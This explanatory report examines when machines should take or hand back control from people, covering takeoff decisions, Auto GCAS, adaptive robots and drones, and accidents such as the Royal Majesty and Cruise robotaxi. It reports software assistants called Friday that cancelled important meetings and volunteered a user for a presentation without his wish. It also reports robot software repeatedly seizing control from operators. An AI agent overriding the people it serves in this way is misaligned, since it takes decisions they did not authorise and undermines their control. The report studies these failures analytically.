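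### An engine failure on the runway

An aircraft accelerating for take-off has a decision speed, called V1. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop. Above V1 there may not be enough runway left to stop, so the pilot should take off on the remaining power and then make an emergency landing.

The rule is simple, but pilots have only a second or two to notice the alert, judge whether it is right, decide what to do and begin stopping. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure. The usual message, "engine failure", also leaves the pilot to work out whether to stop or go, and a slightly higher speed can change the answer.

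Inagaki built a probability model of the decision to continue or abort a takeoff when an engine seems to have failed, and concluded that neither the pilot nor the computer should always make it. The pilot should decide when the plane is far below V1, the highest speed at which the crew can start to abort and still stop on the runway. Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

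Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) contrast Inagaki's model with one by Sheridan and Parasuraman that included only the accuracy of the person and the machine. Inagaki's model also accounts for time, since even a correct decision to stop is useless if the pilot makes it too late. The pilot may therefore be a better judge than the machine at 60 knots but a worse one a few seconds later, with no change in skill.

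A less drastic remedy is to improve the display. A screen could show "Go" or "Abort" so that the pilot doesn't have to do the interpreting. Inagaki's analysis supports such a display, but in experiments he ran with two colleagues, decisions made with the display alone were less accurate than those made when authority could pass between pilot and computer.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Inagaki and Sheridan compare probabilities without assigning a loss to either mistake. The following illustration, which is not part of their model, adds the losses. *p* is the chance that the hazard is real, and *h* is the chance that the person responds to it in time. *M* is the loss from a hazard that nobody handles, and *F* is the loss from acting when there is no hazard. The illustration assumes that the machine's action always works and that the person never acts needlessly.

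If the machine waits, a loss occurs only when the hazard is real and the person fails to respond, so the expected loss is *p*(1 − *h*)*M*. If the machine acts, a loss occurs only when there was no hazard, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F*. The machine should act when the expected loss from waiting is larger than the expected loss from acting.

| *p* | *h* | *M* | *F* | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from acting | Better choice |
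|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 100 | 20 | 36 | 2 | Act |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 100 | 20 | 1 | 16 | Wait |

With these losses, the machine should act once *p* exceeds one third if the person responds 60% of the time, but only once *p* exceeds 0.8 if the person responds 95% of the time. A single fixed threshold will therefore be wrong for some drivers if both a tired beginner and an alert professional might drive the car.

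The assumption that the machine's action works is important. If the action works only with probability *a*, and the person cannot step in after it fails, the machine should act when *p*(*a* − *h*)*M* exceeds (1 − *p*)*F*. A machine that is less likely than the person to handle the hazard should therefore never take over, even if the hazard is certain to be real. When the inspection aircraft loses its link, its operator can't respond, so *h* is zero and even a mediocre procedure may be better than none. The Fire Scout's operators also couldn't respond while they were out of contact, but their helicopter's procedure failed.

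Somebody also has to choose *M* and *F*. An engineer who counts only the driver's inconvenience will set *F* too low, because false braking may also injure people in the car behind, who never agreed to the system.

### Where the machine's confidence comes from

In practice the machine supplies *p* itself, from its sensors and software. The inequality works only if that figure is calibrated, meaning that when the machine gives 0.9, the hazard is real about 90% of the time. Suppose the hazard is real only 30% of the time. With *h* at 0.6, the machine will act because it calculates 36 against 2, but the true comparison is 12 against 14, so it should wait.

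Engineers can easily build in this kind of overconfidence by accident, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a car's detector recognises 95% of real hazards and raises a false alarm in only 1% of safe situations. If one situation in a thousand is hazardous, the detector will raise about ten false alarms for every hazard it catches, so *p* after an alarm is only about 0.09 and the machine should wait. If engineers cut the false alarms to one in a thousand safe situations, *p* rises to about 0.49 and the machine should act.

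Inagaki and Sheridan's formulas don't account for how common danger is, because each starts from a situation that is already safe or already unsafe. This is reasonable for comparing a warning with automatic braking, but to decide whether either should go into a car, engineers need records of ordinary driving as well as tests with staged emergencies. Calibration is also hard to check because a machine that meets a real emergency once in several years produces very little data on whether events it gives a probability of 0.9 happen about 90% of the time.

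The person's chance of responding, *h*, may also depend on the same conditions that mislead the machine. Fog can hide a stopped lorry from both a camera and a driver. An engineer who measures *h* on clear days will overestimate how often the driver can make up for the machine's mistakes.

### What people do once they expect rescue

The value of *h* can also change after the machine is installed. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes an experiment in which twenty students used a cruise control that could slow the car by at most 2.5 metres per second squared. When the car ahead braked at 6.0, the students had to brake for themselves. They had no help in the first three trials. In trials 4 to 10, an alert sounded whenever the system reached its limit. In trial 11 the alert failed to sound, and the students braked significantly later.

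So seven correct alerts were enough to change their behaviour. But the experiment tested reliance on a warning, and people might rely more or less on a machine that brakes for them.

Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, reports that regulators in Japan limited automatic emergency braking to reducing the damage from a collision, although it might have avoided some collisions altogether, because they worried that drivers would otherwise rely on it more.

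He thought the worry was weaker for systems that work only in emergencies. A driver who trusts cruise control can relax or study the route for half an hour, and sees the system work every day. Emergency braking lasts a few seconds, so relying on it frees no useful time. Most drivers never see it work, and if it failed they would have no time to correct it. He doubted that anyone would risk their life by relying on it.

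This is a good argument against people deliberately relying on emergency braking, but a driver who glances at a phone is probably not making that calculation. Even a vague belief that the car will brake could lengthen the glance. Inagaki acknowledges that people may trust a system without evidence. Everyday automation gives more reason for concern. In *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, Walsh (2026) reports that a safety committee for private and other non-airline flying has warned that overreliance on autopilot and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes into terrain.

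Whether a machine improves safety depends on how many hazards it catches and how much less attentive people become when they rely on it. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attentive person working alone handles 95% of hazards, so 5% get through. Engineers add a machine that also catches 95%, and the person becomes less attentive and handles only 60% of those it misses. Now 2% get through. If the person stops watching altogether, 5% get through, the same as without the machine. If the machine catches only 80% and the person handles 60% of the rest, 8% get through, which is worse than having no machine.

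Reliance also shifts the expected-loss comparison towards letting the machine act. With *p* at 0.5, *M* at 100 and *F* at 20, the machine should wait for a person who responds 95% of the time, because the expected loss is 2.5 from waiting and 10 from acting. If that person comes to expect rescue and responds only 60% of the time, the expected loss from waiting rises to 20, so the machine should act. Both calculations are correct, but in the second case the machine has helped create the need for its own intervention. Engineers should therefore measure *h* again after people have used the system for a while.

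But a watchful human may not be the safe default. Pritchett says people are poor monitors and often have to take over in situations they rarely practise. A design that keeps all authority with a person who mostly watches may therefore have a low *h* from the start.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter aircraft provide the best field evidence for letting a machine take control. Fighter pilots can fly into the ground when they black out in hard turns, become disoriented or concentrate too much on a target. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent these crashes. They account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

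In the design Inagaki describes, the computer gives a "pull-up" warning when it predicts a collision with the terrain. If the pilot responds aggressively, the computer does nothing more, and the system stays at level 4. If the pilot doesn't respond, the computer takes control and pulls the aircraft up, which he places at level 6.

The Air Force began using the system on some F-16s in 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page, reports the highest count, with 12 saves involving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, which may be an older total.

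The individual cases are more persuasive than the totals. Popular Science reports that two F-16 pilots lost consciousness over Nevada about six months apart, and that the system recovered both aircraft, taking over at about 2,600 feet in one case. A trainee from an allied country survived a similar blackout and later met the engineers and test pilots who had proved the system (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*). An unconscious pilot has an *h* of zero, so there is little doubt that these aircraft would have crashed without the system.

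The laboratory also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into terrain. A list of saves can't confirm that figure, because it leaves out any equipped aircraft that crashed anyway. The laboratory helped develop the system, so it isn't a neutral source.

A full record would also count needless activations. A pilot may fly low and fast towards a ridge on purpose, and an unwanted pull-up could spoil an attack or expose the aircraft to fire. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, says the system should activate only when required to prevent a ground collision. But Lockheed Martin and the laboratory give no matching count of nuisance activations with their totals. The totals give a good idea of the losses the system has prevented but almost no idea of any harm it has caused, so they aren't enough on their own to fill in both sides of the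 inequality.

The best way for the computer to avoid nuisance activations is probably to wait until the last moment when a pull-up will still clear the ground. A pilot who is conscious and has seen the ridge will normally have turned away by then. If the aircraft is still heading for the ground, the danger is more likely to be real and the pilot is less likely to deal with it, which are both reasons for the computer to act. The computer can wait this long only because it can pull up without a human's reaction time.

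Defence Blog reports that pilots can also override Auto GCAS, but need do nothing to be protected by it. A conscious pilot who disagrees with the computer can therefore overrule it, and an unconscious pilot is still protected. In Inagaki and Sheridan's terms, the override makes the system closer to soft protection than to hard.

Few other machines have such a favourable task. Mountains don't move, so engineers can map them in advance, and pilots almost never intend to fly into one. The rescue is one simple manoeuvre that ends within seconds. By contrast, the inspection aircraft that loses its link has to fly home for several minutes through wind and possibly other traffic, with nobody ready to take control back. Twelve saves by Auto GCAS are strong evidence that brief emergency rescues work, but little evidence that the longer flight is safe.

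The US Navy will also begin installing Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Garmin's Autoland, a more ambitious emergency system for civil aviation, can land an aircraft if the pilot no longer can. More than 2,500 aircraft have it, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded real-world activation. It went well, but one success is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed half the time would have had an even chance of the same result.

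## How can a machine work out when to switch, and how well has it worked?

The expected-loss comparison gives a machine a choice between acting now and leaving the matter to a person. Most machines can also ask a person, wait a while for the answer, do something to gain more time, and decide for themselves if no answer comes. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, worked out how a machine should combine these steps. Their paper first appeared in 2002 and was prompted by failures in their own office.

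### Office assistants that cancelled the wrong meetings

The office belonged to a research group at the University of Southern California. Each member had a software assistant called Friday that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations. Friday had some information about where its user was, but none about what the user intended. It could ask, but constant questions would have annoyed the user.

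The first version of Friday learned from each user's past answers which decisions to make itself and which to hand over to the user. After handing one over, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room not knowing whether to start. The researchers therefore changed Friday to make the decision itself if the user didn't reply within five minutes.

This worked better until the group began running it around the clock. Tambe's assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples, and it also volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. Pynadath's assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. One assistant postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

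The five-minute limit had the same weakness as the inspection aircraft's timer. It depended on how long the user had been silent, but silence didn't make Friday any better at judging what the user wanted. The limit was also the same for every decision, however serious a mistake would be.

### How long should the machine wait for an answer?

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handovers and steps that allow more time for a decision. For example, Friday might ask its user to decide, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if the user doesn't reply, ask again, and then decide itself. The sequence ends as soon as whoever has control makes the decision.

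The method compares strategies by their expected value. It takes the quality of a decision, subtracts a penalty for the time spent waiting for it, and averages the result over all the times at which a reply might come.

Suppose a person's decision is worth 10 and the machine's is worth 6. Replies arrive at a rate of 0.2 a minute, so the average reply takes five minutes, about as long as Friday's users took when they were at their desks. After *t* minutes of waiting, each further minute lowers the decision's value by 0.1*t*, so each minute of delay does more harm than the last.

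A reply improves the decision by 4, and replies arrive at a rate of 0.2 a minute, so the expected gain from waiting is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 a minute. The machine should stop waiting when the loss from delay reaches the same rate, which happens when 0.1*t* = 0.8, at eight minutes.

The answer changes a lot if the user is out of the office. Friday's users took about an hour on average to answer a message on a handheld device. At that rate, the expected gain from waiting is only about 0.07 a minute, and the machine should stop waiting after 40 seconds. The table shows the expected value of several time limits for both users.

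| When the machine decides for itself | User at a desk (average reply 5 minutes) | User out of the office (average reply 1 hour) |
|---|---|---|
| At once, without asking | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| After 40 seconds | 6.5 | 6.02 |
| After 5 minutes | 7.9 | 5.1 |
| After 8 minutes | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| Never | 7.5 | −350 |

A five-minute limit is nearly ideal for the first user but worse than not asking at all for the second. Friday's original limit was bound to be wrong for some users, because they kept moving around. The stakes also varied. Scerri and colleagues found that the five-minute rule works well when the user and the machine make decisions of similar quality, but badly when the user's decisions are ten times better.

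The example also shows why it helps to plan several steps. If the user is at a desk, then after three minutes it is better to take over at once than to wait forever, so a machine with only those two choices would take over then. But the machine can also wait a little longer and still take over later, so the best limit is eight minutes.

A time limit on waiting for a reply makes sense only if there is some reason to stop, such as delay becoming more harmful or a reply becoming less likely. If each minute of waiting does the same harm and the chance of a reply stays the same, the case for waiting is as strong after an hour as after a minute, so a machine that was right to ask is also right to keep waiting. The inspection aircraft has a reason to stop because its battery limits how long it can wait.

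Delaying a decision to give the user more time to reply can be worthwhile, even if the delay does some harm. Postponing a meeting annoys people, but it also means that waiting another few minutes does little harm again. In the model, this helps most when the user is moderately likely to reply, because a user who replies quickly doesn't need the extra time and one who hardly ever replies won't use it. Hovering does something similar for the inspection aircraft, since it uses battery but makes waiting much less dangerous than flying on.

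### Seven months with the new assistants

To choose a strategy, the researchers used a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning under uncertainty. They listed the situations Friday could be in, the actions open to it and the odds of each result, and a computer worked out the best action for every situation. A single meeting had 2,800 possible situations, which differed in details such as the time, the user's location and how often Friday had already postponed the meeting. The method ruled out a fourth postponement. Users could add bans of their own, and some stopped Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime.

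Ten people used the new version heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. About half of most users' meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays without being told to. Scerri and colleagues report that it never repeated the earlier disasters. Its remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking a user a few minutes too early.

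This is encouraging, but it was a before-and-after comparison of the old and new versions, and the designers were among the users. Some of the improvement may also have come from users adapting to the software. Some began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday marked them as late and postponed the meeting.

The elaborate planning wasn't always necessary either. Friday also ran auctions to choose who would present at research meetings, and conditions varied little between auctions. The researchers replaced the planner for that task with three lines of code that asked the team leader, waited and then decided. When they replayed three past auctions, the two versions closed the bidding within hours of each other. In about 70% of randomly generated problems, though, the best strategy included more than one handover.

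As the researchers raised the penalty for rescheduling, Friday at first asked its user more often, then less. It could reschedule without much risk when the penalty was low and safely rule out rescheduling when the penalty was very high, so it needed help mainly in between. An engineer who raises the penalty for one kind of mistake, expecting the machine to consult people more, may therefore find that it consults them less.

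### Learning from a person's corrections

Scerri and his colleagues had to estimate how good each decision-maker was and how quickly people would reply. A machine could instead learn where it needs help by recording when people correct it. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for this, with four levels of autonomy.

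| Level | What the person does | What the machine can learn from |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Performs the action | No feedback signal |
| Verified | Approves each action beforehand | Approval or refusal |
| Supervised | Watches and can take over | An override, or the lack of one |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | No feedback signal |

The machine starts with a list of the levels of autonomy it may use for each action in each situation. It also keeps a running estimate of how often the person will approve, refuse or override its actions. It then plans how to finish its task with the lowest total penalty, counting the person's effort as part of that total.

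A higher level of autonomy can take more of a person's time than a lower one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answering a robot's request to open a door takes a person two minutes, while watching the robot open it takes one. If the person has to override the robot 30% of the time, and each override takes five more minutes, supervision takes 2.5 minutes on average and the robot should ask. If overrides fall to 10%, supervision takes 1.5 minutes on average and the robot should move up a level.

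To find out whether overrides have fallen, the robot has to try the higher level. If that level isn't on its list, it must first get a person's permission. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration. They assume that the human always holds authority, so the robot can work out that more autonomy would be useful but can't grant it to itself.

They call a system level-optimal if, in every situation, it uses the level that would be cheapest if it knew exactly how the person would respond. They prove that a system using gated exploration will eventually become level-optimal, however bad its initial estimates of the person's responses are. The proof needs several conditions:

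- The person responds consistently, and the pattern of responses stays the same over time.
- The machine keeps meeting every situation and trying every action in it.
- Its estimates of the person's responses settle down as feedback accumulates.
- It can reach the best level through a series of steps, each of which the person is willing to allow.

The second condition is awkward for dangerous situations. Engineers want an autonomous car to have as few near-collisions as possible, but the proof only works if the car keeps having them. The proof also describes what happens in the limit, so it doesn't show how many mistakes the machine will make along the way.

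"Optimal" here also means efficient within the limits of what the person will allow, which isn't the same as safe. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that a person who misunderstands the machine's abilities will hold it back, but a person could also overestimate the machine and allow it too much. If a supervisor approves every door because the first twenty were easy, the robot will learn that it doesn't need to ask.

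They tested the method in simulation. In one task, a delivery robot crossed a campus with busy crossings and coloured doors, and had to learn from feedback which doors it could open. At first it asked for approval for 46% of its actions. After 150 runs of the same delivery, it had stopped asking. It did 87.5% of its actions unsupervised and left the rest to a person. By then, after about 275 pieces of feedback, it was using the best level of autonomy in almost every situation it could still reach. When the delivery was different each time, it needed about 450 runs to do this across the whole campus.

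In the other, harder task, a car had to pass an obstacle in its lane by moving into oncoming traffic. Before it pulled out, it could stop and ask for permission. Stopping was no longer safe once it was in the wrong lane, so the researchers let it continue under supervision and relied on the person to override it. The car reached the best level of autonomy in almost 90% of situations with fewer than 60 pieces of feedback. It had encountered the remaining situations too rarely to learn from them, or not at all.

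By the end, the car was passing the obstacle unsupervised, so it had stopped receiving feedback. If the person's judgement changed, or the road changed in a way the car couldn't detect, the car would not be corrected. The inspection aircraft could likewise learn from its operator on every ordinary flight, but not while flying alone after losing its link. Basich and colleagues left tests with people and a real vehicle for later work.

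### Switching when performance drops

A simpler approach is to measure how well the task is going and switch when it goes badly. The disaster-response robot described earlier switches between joypad driving and autonomous navigation this way, by comparing its speed with an ideal.

The ideal speed comes from a route planner that has a clean map, with no sensor noise or unexpected obstacles. At each moment, the software subtracts the robot's actual speed from the ideal speed. To ignore brief hesitations, it keeps a running average of the differences, in which the newest counts for 6% and the previous average for 94%.

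In their first version, Chiou and colleagues switched control whenever this average went above 0.07 metres per second. They chose both numbers by replaying earlier trials, in which people did all the switching, and finding the settings that best matched those people's decisions. The software caps the error at 0.1, so a robot that stopped dead would trigger a switch after 20 readings. A pause of five readings would raise the average to only about 0.03.

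The original design failed in a pilot study because it switched far too often. Its replacement sorted errors into overlapping categories of small, medium and large, and switched only if the error was large and the robot wasn't reversing. A reversing robot is probably getting itself out of trouble, and a switch would interrupt it. With the published settings, the error threshold for switching works out at about 0.074, barely higher than in the original design. The exception for reversing may therefore have mattered more than the new categories.

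Sixteen people tested the new version with a simulated robot, which they drove through a small maze and back. In one part of the maze, the researchers added noise to the robot's sensors, which made autonomous navigation unreliable. In another part, they distracted the operator with puzzles about rotated shapes. All sixteen had done the same task seven months earlier using a version in which only the operator could switch.

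| Simulated robot: who could switch | Time to finish | Workload score | Switches per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only (seven months earlier) | 419 seconds | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Operator and software | 374 seconds | 33.2 | 13.6 |
| Software only | 392 seconds | 28.9 | 3.1 |

When the software could switch autonomy levels, people finished faster, solved the puzzles faster and found the work easier. One participant said that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful". A distracted operator needs that support, but it also leads people to pay less attention.

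Chiou and colleagues point out a serious weakness in the comparison. The operator-only trials always came first, so people may have done better later because they had practised. When both could switch, the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average trial, and for four people it made none. So few switches are unlikely to account for the whole 45-second improvement. The software-only condition provides better evidence, since three well-timed switches were enough to get people through the maze at a good speed.

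### When the operator and the robot fought for control

In the second experiment, twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, drove a real robot through a corridor and offices in a university building. They controlled it from another room and looked for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that stood for disaster victims. After each search they had to sketch on a floor plan what they had found. An unmapped box narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces confused the laser sensor, and the wireless signal was weak in one office. This time each person tried all three arrangements, in varying order.

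| Real robot: who could switch | Time to finish | Workload score | Switches per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (joypad only) | 366 seconds | 38.9 | 0 |
| Operator only | 328 seconds | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| Operator and software | 350 seconds | 29.9 | 15.1 |

Operators who could switch were clearly faster than those who could only use the joypad. Letting the software switch as well brought no measurable benefit. Times in that condition fell between the other two and, with twelve participants, did not differ significantly from either.

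Chiou and colleagues think the main cause was a conflict over control. The software used the middle of each office as the goal, but some operators drove closer to a sign to read it or to get better light on it, and others struggled to squeeze past the box. The software registered a drop in performance and switched to autonomous navigation. The operator, who hadn't finished, switched back. After each switch, the software had to wait a couple of seconds before it could make another, but that wasn't long enough to stop the conflict from repeating.

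Trials in which the software switched more often also took longer, with a correlation of 0.68. The fights may have slowed people down, but the experiment can't show that they did. The software was designed to step in when people did badly, so slower operators would have triggered more switches even if every switch had helped them.

Drivers in Inagaki's simulator objected similarly when the car stopped them from changing lanes. But Inagaki's computer was always right, while the robot's software sometimes misjudged where the operator wanted to go. Better predictions of the operator's intentions would fix the robot's mistakes, but the drivers' reaction suggests that some people would still object.

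Time pressure may explain why the software was more useful in Inagaki's experiments. A driver about to hit a braking car or a pilot close to take-off speed has no time to consider who should be in control. The robot's operators had time to notice a problem, think about it and press a button, and several said this was easy enough that they didn't need the software. The case for letting the machine change its own level of autonomy is weakest when the person is present, attentive and not in a hurry.

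Chiou and colleagues suggest that the operator and the software could negotiate. The operator could refuse a switch mid-manoeuvre, and the software could insist only in an emergency. They also suggest that the software should give its reason for switching. Either change might have helped here. An operator who saw the reason "no progress towards office centre" would have known at once what had gone wrong.

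Other researchers have tried to make the machine learn when to switch. Chiou and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes that learns which level to choose so that people have to rescue the robot as rarely as possible. Contreras and colleagues suggest that large language models could adjust a robot's level of autonomy using information its designers never planned for. Such a model might have recognized that the operator was reading a sign. But an engineer could not check a language model in full, as they could Chiou's rule, which is short enough to write on a card.

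### Lowering autonomy when the camera becomes unreliable

The robot's software measured the result of the task, so it could react only after performance had dropped. A machine could instead check whether it can trust its own sensors. *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) proposes this for search-and-rescue drones being developed at the University of Notre Dame.

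Suppose a drone searching a riverbank detects what might be a person, with a confidence of 0.43. It could ask the operator what to do, or it could start tracking the person whenever its confidence passes a fixed threshold. A threshold can be unreliable because image-recognition software can give wrong detections high confidence scores when the scene differs from its training images. If those images included very little snow, a high score on a snowy day is weak evidence that the drone has found a person.

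The proposed system would therefore check the model's reliability in two more ways. It would analyse each image several times with different parts of the model switched off, and treat large differences between the results as a sign of uncertainty. It would also compare the weather, terrain and viewing angle with those in the training images, and estimate how often the model detects people correctly in such conditions. The drone would act by itself if the model seemed reliable, and otherwise temporarily lower its own level of autonomy and ask the operator to confirm.

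The designers would use different thresholds for lowering and restoring autonomy to keep the drone from switching back and forth in patchy fog. For example, the drone might start asking for help when its estimated reliability fell below 0.6 and stop only when it rose above 0.8. The robot's software had no such gap. Adding one might have prevented some needless switching, but it wouldn't have corrected a mistake about the goal.

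A machine that reduces its own independence still depends on someone being available, even if it seems safer than one that increases it. If snow affects every drone at once, the operator may receive ten requests in a minute. Abraham and colleagues would rank the requests by priority and let the other drones use their best judgement until the operator could review them. Some drones would then be acting alone even though their vision had become unreliable. Abraham and colleagues limit the approach to tasks where a person has time to respond, but without a link nobody can respond. In that case, an aircraft with an unreliable camera needs an action that doesn't depend on the camera, such as climbing and flying home by satellite positioning.

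The paper describes a design and leaves the full implementation for later, so it offers no evidence yet that the reliability estimates would be accurate enough to use.

### What laboratory tasks can show about rare, dangerous switches

None of these studies is large enough to show that dangerous switches are rare. If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. The new version of Friday monitored nearly 700 meetings without a disaster. If each meeting counts as a trial, disasters could happen in as many as one in about 230 meetings. That rate might be acceptable for an office assistant, but not for an aircraft flying near people.

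The robot experiments were much smaller. In the second one, the software made about 41 switches in total across twelve operators. To show that fewer than one switch in 10,000 is dangerous, researchers would need about 30,000 switches with no dangerous ones, or roughly 730 experiments of that size. They would also have to assume that results from a university corridor apply to collapsed buildings.

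Learning methods also work less well for rare events, because they have fewer examples to learn from. The simulated car did well in the situations it met often, but it hadn't found the best level of autonomy in a tenth of situations, which were the unusual ones. A wrong switch is also more likely to catch people unprepared in those situations.

The experiments also left out the case in which a machine most needs to switch for itself. Chiou and colleagues argue that their software would be valuable if the robot lost contact with its operator or the operator became incapacitated, but they didn't test either situation. Their weak wireless signal delayed communication but didn't cut it off completely. This omission seems common. Contreras and colleagues reviewed 38 papers on mobile robots with arms and found that researchers often ignored communication delays or didn't measure them.

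Small experiments are much better at finding faults than at measuring how often they occur. A brief pilot showed that the first switching rule was too sensitive, and a trial with just twelve volunteers showed that operators would fight the second one. Friday's designers found four separate faults by using it themselves. Researchers can also stage rare events. A team could cut the inspection aircraft's link a hundred times behind the same ridge, with a low battery or a strong headwind, and learn a great deal about how it copes. But these tests would not show how often such conditions occur together on real inspections, and the team could stage only the problems it had thought of.

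## How does a change of autonomy go wrong?

Accident investigators find failures that nobody thought to test for. In several of their cases, a machine changed its level of autonomy badly or failed to change it when it should have. A change of autonomy has five stages: a trigger starts it, the software selects a mode, control transfers, the machine runs in the new mode, and it later returns to the old one.

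| Stage | What can go wrong | Example with the inspection aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | It fires for no good reason | A loose plug in the van silences a link that is otherwise fine |
| Trigger | It doesn't fire when it should | Heartbeats still arrive, but the video has frozen |
| Trigger | Somebody forges it | A jammer in a parked car silences the link |
| Choice of mode | The software picks the wrong mode | The aircraft climbs to regain the signal with too little battery left to climb |
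| Transition | Nobody notices, or the person taking over isn't ready | The operator keeps moving the stick, unaware that it no longer does anything |
| New mode | The mode is unsafe in those surroundings | The aircraft hovers in the path of a low-flying helicopter |
| Return | The machine switches back and forth | The aircraft regains and loses the signal at the edge of the ridge |
| Return | The machine obeys an out-of-date command | A "descend" from two minutes ago arrives when the aircraft is above a live conductor |

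### False and forged triggers

A false trigger may cause only a brief hover, but outsiders can also create one on purpose, and they don't always need a jammer. In July 2023, protesters in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The cone made the car stop and wait for help, so they didn't need to break into its software.

Fake signals can also prevent a switch that should happen. In 2013, Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin broadcast fake GPS signals to a yacht in the Mediterranean, with its owner's consent. The signals matched the real ones at first and then slowly drifted away from them, so no alarm sounded. The crew steered the yacht off course to correct an error that existed only on their screens.

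### The ship that didn't know it was lost

A cruise ship had drifted off course in a similar way 18 years earlier, without any attacker. On 10 June 1995 the Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board when it ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought the ship was about 17 miles from where it grounded. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

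About 52 minutes after departure, the antenna cable of the satellite receiver worked loose. The receiver switched itself to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. From then on, the autopilot "no longer corrected for the effects of wind, current, or sea", according to a later NTSB letter. Over more than 33 hours, wind and sea pushed the ship sideways at an average of about half a knot, too slowly for anyone on board to feel.

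The receiver did indicate the change. It chirped for one second in total, displayed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a screen about three inches high, and marked its data as invalid. It also closed an electrical switch that could have set off a louder alarm, but nobody had connected one.

Another company had made the autopilot, and its engineers expected that a satellite receiver would send blank fields or stop transmitting when it had no position. This receiver instead kept sending complete positions labelled as satellite data and changed only the validity marker, which the autopilot didn't read. The autopilot's maker told investigators that nobody had mentioned during the ship's construction that the receiver could fall back on dead reckoning.

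As another safeguard, the autopilot kept its own dead-reckoning position and would sound a loud alarm if the receiver's position differed from it by more than 200 metres. That check became useless once the receiver was dead reckoning too, because both estimates left out the same drift. The bridge also had an independent radio-positioning system, which showed the ship's true location after the grounding. The autopilot could not compare the receiver with the radio system, and the officers treated the radio system as a backup.

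Strictly speaking, the autopilot's level of autonomy never changed, and that was part of the problem. It kept steering as before after losing the information that made it safe to steer alone. Its designers had intended it to sound an alarm or show on every navigation display that it was using an estimate, but it missed the mode change in the component it depended on.

The officers also missed the change. Human-factors researchers call it mode confusion when a person acts on a mistaken belief about which mode a machine is in. All the watch officers knew what "DR" and "SOL" meant, but they testified that they hadn't seen the letters during their watches.

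Mode confusion also affected how the officers interpreted other evidence. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes, and assumed it was that buoy. It was probably a different one, about 15 miles from the buoy he expected. After the second officer took over the watch, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several red lights. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He never saw the next buoy, but he told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". A few minutes after the master left the bridge, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the second officer again did nothing.

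The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the second officer's failure to act, the cruise line's training and the design of the bridge system. The autopilot's manual had warned that navigators might lose interest when overseeing a faultless system. A louder alarm would probably have helped, but officers also need a reason to doubt a display that has been accurate for years.

### The robotaxi that moved again

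The Royal Majesty's autopilot kept its mode when it should have changed, but a system can also change to the wrong mode. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. Almost instantly, it changed mode and started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

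| Time after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 seconds | A front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 seconds | The car stops |
| 1.83 seconds | It begins to pull over |
| 3.8 seconds | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect and find the car already moving |
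| 5.8 seconds | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a degraded mode, and the car begins to stop |
| 8.8 seconds | The car stops for good |

Exponent, an engineering firm, analysed the crash in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The car could respond to a collision by making an emergency stop or by pulling over into the outermost lane. The software had located the pedestrian incorrectly, so it classified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over.

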